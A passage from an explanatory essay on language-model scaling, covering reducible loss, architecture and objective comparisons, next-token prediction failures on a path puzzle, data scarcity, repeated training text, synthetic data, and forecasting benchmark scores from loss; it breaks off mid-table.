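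Researchers can sometimes show that part of a model's loss is reducible without estimating the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took three models, each with 9.7 billion parameters, that differed only in their random seed. On the web pages from 2026, the models had an average loss of 0.644 bits per byte. When the researchers combined the three sets of predictions, the loss fell to 0.628. At least 0.016 bits per byte of the average loss was therefore reducible. The true amount is probably larger, because combining predictions can't remove mistakes that all three models share.

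## Changing the task or objective compared with changing the architecture

Nearly all the loss curves described so far come from transformers that learn by predicting the next token. Another architecture might reach the same loss with less computation, or get closer to the lowest possible loss. A model might also learn things from a different training objective that it doesn't learn from next-token prediction. Researchers disagree about whether the architecture or the objective matters more, and some have tested this by changing one while holding the other fixed.

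*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems containing knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

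Sutton recommends networks that make better use of extra computation, although people often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" to argue that network design hardly matters. He also wants systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", so the essay doesn't endorse learning from human text.

James Betker, who was training generative models at OpenAI, made a stronger claim in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He had noticed that very different image generators produced the same images after enough training on the same data, and concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, but he gave no measurements. Part of his claim is true by definition in the limit, because two networks with no reducible loss on the same source must give the same probabilities in every context that the source produces. They can still differ in other contexts.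 In experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, for example, LSTMs did much better than transformers on sequences longer than those in training.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that predicting raw tokens or pixels is the wrong task. In his view, it uses a model's capacity on details that nobody could predict, and a model should instead predict an abstract description of what comes next. He also objects that errors add up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing an error.

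*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* replies that a system could check its answer and go back to fix mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays at 1%. If more training reduces it to 0.001%, the chance of an error in 200 tokens falls to 0.2%. The objection therefore applies to using an imperfect predictor and doesn't show that prediction can't become nearly perfect.

### A better constant and a better exponent

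A change to a network can help in two quite different ways. Write the loss after training with computation C as

$$L(C)=E+\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where E is the floor. Lowering the constant A saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. If α is 0.1, cutting A by 10% lets a model reach the same loss with 2.9 times less computation, whether the training run is tiny or enormous. Raising the exponent α saves a larger proportion as the run grows. A small experiment can therefore make an improvement of this kind look unimportant.

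In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on tokens near the start of the context, but the LSTMs fell behind on later ones. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at any earlier token. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures and found that which one performed best could change with scale.

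*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the exponents directly by training LSTMs, transformers with 2017-style components and modern transformers on the same web text. The last column below follows from those exponents.

| Network | Exponent α | Extra computation needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
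| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |

At a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer, and at 2.5 nats it needed 29 times as much. Most changes to transformers since 2017 made a much smaller difference, usually less than a factor of two each, and their benefits overlapped. In one small test, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the modern transformer was measured to be only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

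An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scales. When they extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the amount that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, they got a factor of 3,360. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing computation between parameters and text as the Chinchilla paper recommends contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

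The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiment, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured losses at small scale. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning transformers. Other studies found that exponents hardly differ between architectures, and Cagnetta and colleagues got similar exponents from several kinds of network.

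The fitted floor is about 1.9 nats for all three networks, which suggests that architecture changes the speed of learning but not the limit. This is weak evidence, because the losses were still far above the floor when the comparison ended, and the fitting procedure only allowed floors between 1.3 and 2.2. The networks also processed just 128 tokens at a time, so the experiment couldn't show whether an LSTM's limited memory would give it a higher floor on long documents.

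### Better data and better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues used the same text throughout, so their experiments couldn't detect progress that came from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the text and the training recipe, which includes the architecture, the method of adjusting the parameters and settings such as the learning rate. They trained small models using combinations of seven public transformer recipes and seven public text collections, from 2019 to 2025.

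At the largest scale tested, a model trained on the newest text reached the same benchmark score with one-twelfth of the computation needed with the 2019 text. The newest recipe reduced the computation by a factor of 3.7 compared with the oldest. The two gains were mostly independent, so a better recipe usually helped regardless of the training text.

Their oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already uses a transformer, so the study leaves out the switch from LSTMs, which accounts for most of the gain in the other study. The two results are compatible if one change of architecture made a huge difference and later improvements came mostly from the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests something similar, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) adds that new architectures and training methods may be starting to contribute more again.

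The benchmark also affects which training text looks best. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, gave worse results than the much smaller 2019 collection of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test about patents might have reversed the ranking. Part of the gain from "better" data may come from training models on text that resembles the test.

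Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping training stable or reducing memory use. A comparison of small models hardly measures that benefit. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

### A puzzle that ordinary training fails to solve

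All these studies kept next-token prediction as the objective. For *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a puzzle on which that objective fails, even though the right method is simple. Several chains of numbered points start from the same centre, for example:

$$7\to3\to9\to4\qquad\qquad 7\to5\to2\to8$$

The model receives the links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (4), and must output the path 7, 3, 9, 4. Each puzzle has different numbers, so memorising paths doesn't help. The simple method is to work backwards. The only link to 4 comes from 9, and the only link to 9 comes from 3, so the path must begin with 7, 3.

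During training, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier ones, a method called teacher forcing. It can predict the 9 by finding the link that starts with the preceding 3, without using the goal. This works for every step except the choice between 3 and 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan named the shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

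Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, learned 200,000 training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles they chose the right chain no more often than chance. A model started on the wrong chain nearly always followed it to the end.

With two chains, a model that guesses the first step and then follows the links has a loss of 1 bit per puzzle. The irreducible loss is zero, because the puzzle determines the answer. A researcher who didn't know this might see the loss level off at 1 bit and conclude that the first step was unpredictable.

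The first step is hard to learn for much the same reason as parity. The model has to make several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup makes the final answer useless. If there were ten possible operations for each of five lookups, only one combination in 100,000 would do better than guessing. The model could have learned these lookups one at a time from the later tokens, since getting from 4 back to 9 takes only one lookup. But it already predicts those tokens with the shortcut, so it has nothing left to learn from them.

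More data doesn't help, because the shortcut works equally well on every new puzzle. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two chains of five points and increased the number of training puzzles and the size of the model. Accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50%.

Reversing the answer solves the problem. If the model has to write 4, 9, 3, 7, each token takes one lookup, and even small networks learn to do it. The architecture, objective and information in the puzzle stay the same. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the earlier answer tokens with blanks, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. This worked on some easier puzzles, where the model learned the tokens nearest the goal first. On most puzzles, the task was too hard for the models to learn even the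 training examples.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) disputes that the puzzle shows a general flaw in next-token prediction. Ordinary training failed in his experiments too, even with only nine points. But randomly hiding some of the earlier answer tokens, a common way of adding noise to training data, made small puzzles learnable. If the 3 is hidden, the model can't follow the link from 3 to 9, so it has to work back from 4. This teaches it one of the lookups needed for the first step. Listing the links of each chain in order also made some puzzles learnable without changing the answers.

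Frydenlund's changes reduce the difficulty but don't remove it, since models succeeded less as the chains became longer or more numerous. The changes show that the failure depends on small details of the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories, where a writer may have to plan the backstory before writing the conflict that comes first, but they didn't test this. Text has many partial clues that the puzzle lacks, and people often write down plans, outlines and summaries, which give a model practice at the individual steps.

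### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, a network has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. One output predicts the next token, and another predicts the token after that without being given the next one. The model can generate text using only the next-token output, in which case the extra outputs affect only what it learns during training.

On the puzzle with two chains of five points, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with half a million training examples. Huang and colleagues use a simplified two-layer transformer and chains of three points to explain why. The extra output has to predict the goal when the ordinary output is predicting the middle point. The goal is in the prompt, so the first layer soon learns to find it. The second layer then needs only one lookup to find the point that leads to the goal.

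They also tested trees that branch at every step, where following the previous point is no longer enough. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Two harder tasks, Countdown and 3-SAT, gave very different results. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

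| Number of tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction failed on a puzzle with five chains of five points, even with four outputs. A model that instead learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved every test puzzle. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports that a pretrained GPT-2 model solved several versions of the puzzle when special tokens were added to the text to predict further ahead.

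Losses under different objectives aren't directly comparable. Suppose a text says "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. A perfect next-token predictor has a loss of 1 bit on the first word and zero on the second. An output that has to predict the second word without seeing the first has a loss of 1 bit on that word too, however good it is. If a system used separate outputs for the two words and sampled each word independently, it would write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time.

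### Predicting the network's own state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tested a method closer to LeCun's proposal. A transformer turns the context into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. The researchers added a small network to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. The transformer is trained both to predict tokens and to make its hidden states predictable in this way.

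An ordinary transformer can look back at earlier tokens at any point, so it has little need to keep a complete summary of them. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, each hidden state contains everything in the context that is relevant to predicting later tokens. The small network could then predict the rest of the text from that state, updating it after each token.

The method solved nearly all the chain puzzles, including one with seven chains of seven points that the other methods tested failed to solve. A repeat of the experiment with random walks through Manhattan replaced 75% of the model's turns with other legal turns. The ordinary transformer still reached its destination on 85% of routes. Both state prediction and multi-token prediction raised this to 95%. The ordinary transformer treated two routes to the same place consistently 65% of the time, compared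 with 71% for the model that predicted its own state.

The differences nearly disappeared on real text. In the largest of these comparisons between objectives, Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

| Objective | Perplexity on similar web pages | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 10.52 | 58.82% |
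| One extra token | 10.90 | 58.73% |
| Two extra tokens | 11.00 | 58.69% |
| Hidden state, one step ahead | 10.83 | 58.79% |
| Hidden state, two steps ahead | 10.88 | 59.21% |

Every alternative raised perplexity slightly, meaning the model became worse at predicting the next token. The best alternative improved average accuracy by 0.39 percentage points, but the improvement was inconsistent across benchmarks. Its clearest benefit was up to 3.3 times faster text generation, because the small network could predict several tokens ahead for the transformer to check together.

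Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so they didn't test whether a model can plan a long answer. Huang and colleagues note that multi-token prediction has improved results in math and programming, and that DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of late 2024, uses it. Larger models might benefit more. But a gain from 50% to 100% on a puzzle is a poor guide to the gain on ordinary text.

The results don't settle LeCun's case against predicting tokens, because all these models still also predicted tokens. There is also evidence that token prediction by itself leads to some abstraction. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes studies of models trained only to predict the next token, which found internal patterns for people and places whose names span several tokens.

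### Rewarding thoughts that improve a prediction

A further proposal lets the model write private reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. Training then rewards the reasoning if it makes the real next token more likely. For context x, next token y and private reasoning z, a natural reward is

$$\log_2 q(y\,|\,x,z)-\log_2 q(y\,|\,x)$$

If a model gives the correct answer to a long multiplication a probability of 0.001 at first and 0.9 after working it out, the reward for the reasoning is log2(900), or about 9.8 bits. Any text can supply this kind of reward, whereas in reinforcement learning after pretraining the reward usually comes from a judge or a test of the model's answer.

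This would let a model work through a hard step privately, which ordinary pretraining doesn't allow. Reasoning can't lower the irreducible loss, but it could help with sums, proofs and puzzles, where the context determines an answer that the network can't compute in one pass.

It also takes a lot of computation, because the model may have to write hundreds of tokens of reasoning to predict one token of text. The reasoning has to save enough training elsewhere to make up for this. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining computation would, but that estimate covers reasoning models in general, so it doesn't show how well the idea works during pretraining.

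### Whether next-token loss rewards shortcuts

*Is Pre-training Hitting a Wall?*, a blog post based on a discussion with the machine-learning researcher Aviral Kumar, argues that the objective is the main obstacle to further progress. According to the post, next-token training teaches a model any pattern that lowers the loss, including ones unrelated to causes or logic. Once the model has learned the useful patterns, more training on the same data mostly teaches it misleading ones, which later training may hide without removing. The post offers no experiments to support these claims.

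The argument combines several problems. One is learning noise, such as a coincidence that appears in only one document. This is a danger when a model reads the same text many times. But learning such a coincidence can't improve predictions on new text, so a falling loss on new text is evidence that the model is learning patterns that recur.

Some patterns recur without being causal. For example, in a collection of exam papers, the longest of four answers might be right 60% of the time. A model that can't do the questions will predict better if it learns to favour long answers. Once it can work out the right answer with certainty, following the length would only increase the loss, so better prediction eventually removes the shortcut. But if the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, even a perfect predictor will use the length, and it will do badly on an exam where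 the right answers are short.

The post also says that planning, spatial relations and causes don't have the left-to-right structure that next-token models need. This is wrong about what such models can represent, because next-token probabilities multiply to give the probability of any sequence and can therefore describe every possible source of text. The chain puzzle supports the narrower claim that training may fail to find the right predictions when a shortcut is easier to learn.

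Changing the objective wouldn't remove most misleading correlations. The post suggests training models to fill in hidden words, but a model trained this way can also learn that long answers tend to be right. Exams with answers of equal length would help more. So would letting the model act and see the results, which the post also recommends. According to the post, a new architecture alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

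### The limit and the speed of reaching it

A perfect next-token predictor already gives the right probabilities for any number of future tokens, because its successive predictions can be multiplied together. Training it to predict several tokens at once would therefore add no information. Nor would training it to predict hidden states, as long as the text and context stay the same, so neither objective changes the theoretical limit.

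For a real network, the objective can determine whether training gets near that limit. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on the chain puzzle, next-token training stayed at chance regardless of the amount of data or capacity, while a small change in the objective produced perfect answers. Reversing the path or hiding some tokens also worked in some cases, so the obstacle was the combination of objective, data format and training method. On ordinary text, Teoh and colleagues found no comparable improvement at 1.3 billion parameters, and next-token loss got slightly worse. Some objectives, such as training diffusion models to fill in hidden tokens in any order, may matter more when text is scarce.

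The best evidence on architecture also suggests a difference in how fast the loss falls as computation increases, but that difference can be enormous. If the fitted exponents hold, the ratio of the computation an LSTM needs to what a modern transformer needs grows 18-fold with each halving of the reducible loss. After three halvings, it has grown nearly 6,000-fold, so a transformer might reach a loss that no LSTM anyone could afford to train would reach.

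Changing what a model has to predict can change the limit on what a perfect predictor can do. A model that perfectly predicts text by people who make arithmetic mistakes will make those mistakes as often as they do, but it will make none if the answers in its training text are corrected. Rewarding right answers has a similar effect, as does training on the results of new experiments, which can settle questions the old text left open. A better architecture or a different way of predicting the same text cannot change this limit.

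## Training when new text runs short

A learner approaches the limits described so far only as its training text grows without end, but people have written a finite amount. A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again, change the training method so the model learns more from each page, or generate new text with a model.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much public text people have written. It starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages, at about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, it puts the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 to 2,100 trillion, and the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, at 3,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most public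 training collections, holds about 130 trillion tokens.

Those totals are raw, and much of the web is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judge from filtering experiments that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. That leaves very roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens from the indexed web. They then multiply by as much as 5, because a model can learn from the same text more than once, to get an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion includes repeats, so the amount of distinct good text is a few times smaller.

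The training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4 times a year up to 2024, when Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would pass 300 trillion in the fourth year. Villalobos and colleagues also allow for limits on computing power, and their 80% range for when models will use the whole stock is 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, puts growth slightly higher, at 2.7 times a year, and also forecasts that good human text will become scarce.

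An earlier forecast by the same group was too pessimistic. In 2022 they estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected models to use them up by 2024. They raised the estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text a few times does little harm.

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a network of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion fresh tokens would end up 0.011 nats above the floor, or 0.031 with Hoffmann's original constants. So on the fitted curve, the average loss would be nearly as low as it can go by the time the text ran out. I don't find this very reassuring, because the curve comes from runs with at most 500 billion tokens, and a gap of that size is enough to hide thousands of rare skills the network hasn't learned.

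Some kinds of text are also already scarce. Filtering one large web collection leaves about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023).

### Reading the same text again

An epoch is one pass through the training text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and found that training for up to four epochs worked almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had a loss 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for one epoch.

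To predict the effect of more repeats, they replaced the amount of data in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount:

$$D'=U+U\,R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The first repeat is worth 97% as much as the same amount of fresh text, and each later repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes over the same text are therefore worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. For 16 passes the figure is 10.5 times, and for 40 it is 14.9. It never exceeds 16, however many passes are made.

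According to this formula, an extra pass over the text may not lower the loss, but it never raises it. But some models trained on 44 passes got worse partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimates their final loss. Muennighoff and colleagues expected suitable regularisation to prevent this decline in performance.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeats directly by training models of the same size on fresh text for comparison. Their main experiments used models with 23 to 361 million parameters. The second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, in line with the earlier work. But for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after only four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. About a quarter of the repeated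 runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, a result the formula above can't represent.

They found that the extra loss from using repeats instead of fresh text depends on one quantity:

$$\text{extra loss}\approx0.0203\,z^{1.07}\ \text{bits per byte},\qquad z=\frac{R\,N}{U}$$

where N is the number of parameters. If a network with 150 million parameters reads a billion tokens five times, its loss is about 0.012 bits per byte higher than if it had read five billion different tokens. For a network twice as large, the difference is about 0.025. When Chai and Xiong fixed the text at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

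A model's loss can be up to 0.46 bits per byte higher if it reads each part of the text several times in a row than if the repeats are spread out.

Often only one kind of training text is scarce, such as text in a small language or on a specialised subject, and developers can mix it with plentiful text of other kinds. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) extends the scaling formulas to this case. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to scarce English text could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested the models only on English.

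### A fixed text and unlimited computation

Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe throughout, so a better recipe might allow more repeats. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go on a fixed text with unlimited computation and a tuned recipe. They used 200 million tokens of web text and networks with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

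With the usual recipe, the loss on new text eventually rose as the number of passes over the training data or the number of parameters increased. The network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even though the number of passes was tuned separately for each. The best loss was 3.75 nats per token.

The first improvement was stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, so the network finds it harder to memorise a coincidence from a single page. The best setting for the larger networks was over 30 times the standard one. With this change, larger networks always did better, and the losses followed

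$$L=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with N in billions of parameters. A single network of unlimited size would therefore reach 3.43.

Kim and colleagues then trained several networks, together called an ensemble, on the same text with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. Averaging cancels some of the mistakes that only one member makes. Three networks with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat 3.43, the limit for a single network of any size. Large ensembles did best when their members trained for more passes and with less weight decay than the best single network. Each member probably overfit somewhat, but in a different way from the others.

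| Recipe, with 200 million tokens of text | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Standard, best settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of networks with 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

At a loss of 3.17, a model typically gives the right token 1.8 times the probability that the standard model does. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. All but the first figure in the table are extrapolations, and the last is the limit of a curve fitted to the limits of other curves. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained combined five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

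In repeat experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.23 or 0.24 towards a floor between 1.89 and 1.96 for the standard recipe, strong weight decay and the unlimited ensembles. If those fits are right, a better recipe has the same effect as multiplying the amount of text by a constant factor at every scale, and it doesn't lower the floor.

Unlimited computation removed only about a third of the standard recipe's reducible loss on 200 million tokens, measured from that floor. Removing half of the reducible loss with the standard recipe would take 18 to 20 times as much text. Training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, so a fivefold gain in data efficiency makes up for less than two years' growth.

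"Unlimited computation" here means more and larger networks of one kind. Solomonoff's mixture might predict much better from the same 200 million tokens. These results therefore indicate a limit on what current methods can learn from a small text, but not on what the text contains.

The gains carried over to other tests, including mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of this gain came from a change in settings. Processing fewer examples per step raised a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, but the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings.

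*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes slowrun, a benchmark that limits training to 100 million tokens of web text but allows almost unlimited computation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) aims to model the lowest loss that any training settings can reach for a given network size and amount of unique text.

### Diffusion models on scarce text

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. There are 1,023 ways to hide one or more tokens in a ten-token sentence, so the model can train on a different prediction task each time it sees the sentence, while a next-token model repeats the same one.

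*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion models with next-token models trained on repeated text. The next-token models did better with ordinary amounts of computation but overfitted with more passes over the text. The diffusion models kept improving and ended with lower losses on new text and better results on other tasks.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) replied that most of the advantage comes from hiding tokens at random, not from the diffusion objective itself. Next-token models did as well or better when trained with similar random noise and weight decay. I find this convincing because it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about the standard amount of weight decay. A next-token model with ordinary settings is a weak baseline when the training text is repeated many times.

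Repeating data may eventually hurt diffusion models too. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) develops a scaling law to predict how many passes they can make over the same data before their performance degrades.

### Why generated text seems to add nothing

Models can easily produce enough text. OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in 2024, and Villalobos and colleagues point out that a year of that output is close to their estimate of how much high-quality text Common Crawl contains. It is less obvious that a model can learn anything from text another model made up.

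The data processing inequality seems to rule it out. A source produces the original text, training turns that text into a model, and the model produces new text without consulting the source again. Therefore

$$I(\text{source};\text{generated text})\;\le\;I(\text{source};\text{original text})$$

and the generated text can't contain any information about the source that the original text lacked.

Training on generated text can also make a model worse. Suppose a model of people's heights consists of one number, the average, and heights vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the model is fitted to measurements of 100 people, its average is typically off by 1 cm. If a new model is then fitted only to 100 heights generated around that average, it has the old error plus a new one of similar size. After 100 such rounds, the typical error is 10 cm.

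The result is very different if we keep the measurements and add each generated batch to them. The second batch is half of the data, so it contributes half as much error, the third contributes a third as much, and so on. The typical error stays below

$$\sqrt{1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{16}+\dots}=1.28\text{ cm}$$

however many rounds there are. Adding the generated heights is fairly safe, but it never improves on the original measurements.

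Language models show a similar pattern. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Ilia Shumailov and others in which models trained repeatedly on model output wrote increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, a problem known as model collapse. Rare items are the easiest to lose. A word that occurs once in a million words is missing from about 37% of samples of a million words, and a model trained only on one of those samples can't learn the word. Several other studies they cite found that mixing in human text reduces the damage.

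### How generated text can help anyway

The inequality limits what an observer with unlimited computation could extract from the text, but real training extracts much less. A page that lists the prime factors of large numbers gives such an observer no new information, but a network that can't work out the factors can learn a great deal from it. For the same reason, epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure described earlier, depends on how much computation the observer can do.

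Kim and colleagues had a network of 300 million parameters generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new network of the same size and design from scratch on the mixture. The new network's loss matched the 3.43 limit for a single network of any size, while the best 300-million-parameter network trained only on the original text reached 3.57. One explanation is that the new network (the student) combines what it learns from the original text with what it learns from the first network (the teacher), much like an ensemble of two. When the teacher was an ensemble of eight networks with a loss of 3.32, a single student reached 3.36.

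*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) studies generated text in the same setting but uses an outside model to write it. The outside model can pass on information from its own training text, so a gain doesn't show that a model could have learned the same thing from the 200 million tokens alone.

Generated text is most useful when it can be checked. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of being right at least once, and a checking program can pick out the correct solutions for training. Villalobos and colleagues give the examples of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which trained entirely on generated geometry problems. If the check is a laboratory experiment, the result can also add new information about the world, and the inequality no longer applies.

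Epoch AI expects this kind of data to let training runs keep growing even if the supply of human text grows much more slowly. But a model has to produce a right answer before a checker can select it. If the chance of a right answer is one in a trillion, even 500 million attempts will almost certainly produce no right answer to learn from. Epoch AI cites early evidence that training on a model's own checked answers may have such a limit, though it considers the question open. It also expects hard problems with easily checked answers to become more valuable as training data.

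## What models gained in ability as they were scaled up

The Chinchilla formula lets a developer forecast a model's log loss before training it. It doesn't predict which exam questions the model will get right or which programs it will be able to write, though people build larger models to gain those abilities. Forecasting them also requires predicting test scores from loss, which is much less reliable. Recent models can't show how much ability text prediction alone can produce, because developers have also used reinforcement learning to train the leading models since late 2024.

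### Forecasting test scores from small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast scores on multiple-choice tests in two steps. They start with the "task loss", which is a model's log loss on the text of the correct answer, given the question, in bits per byte. They predict this from the number of parameters and training tokens, using the Chinchilla formula with separate constants for each test. Then they convert the task loss L into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

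$$\text{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

where a, b, k and L₀ are constants fitted for each test. A weak model has a high task loss and can only guess, so the curve is flat at that end. It flattens again near 100% for strong models, and accuracy changes quickly in between.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted both steps to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then forecast the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 13 billion. Training all the small models took less than 1% of the computation that the two large ones needed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the results were:

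| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7% | 63.8% |

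The forecasts for the two ARC tests were about 10 points too low because the predicted task loss was too high and the curve from loss to accuracy gave too low an accuracy for any given loss. Scores on these tests also vary more between nearby points in the same training run than scores on most other tests.

The method probably looks more reliable here than it would on tests chosen at random. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests because the small models' scores on them didn't rise steadily with scale. They also added an artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy to every curve, partly because some small models were too weak to show where the curve would rise.

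Scores also depend on the format of the test. In the table, a model's choice is the answer text on which it has the lowest loss per byte. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the answers labelled A to D and has to give a letter. Models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, so with that format the small models would all have scored near chance, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

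### Why a smooth loss can produce sudden gains

Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and its S-shaped curve has a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −20 and L₀ = 1. As the task loss falls from 1.3 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy rises from 25% to 26%, 34%, 63% and then 91%. A researcher who had only tested models with a loss above 1.2 would see almost no progress and couldn't tell where the steep part begins.

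The rise is even steeper for long answers in which every step has to be right. An example would be a 30-step calculation in which each tenfold increase in scale halves the chance of a mistake at each step.

| Scale | Mistakes per step | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
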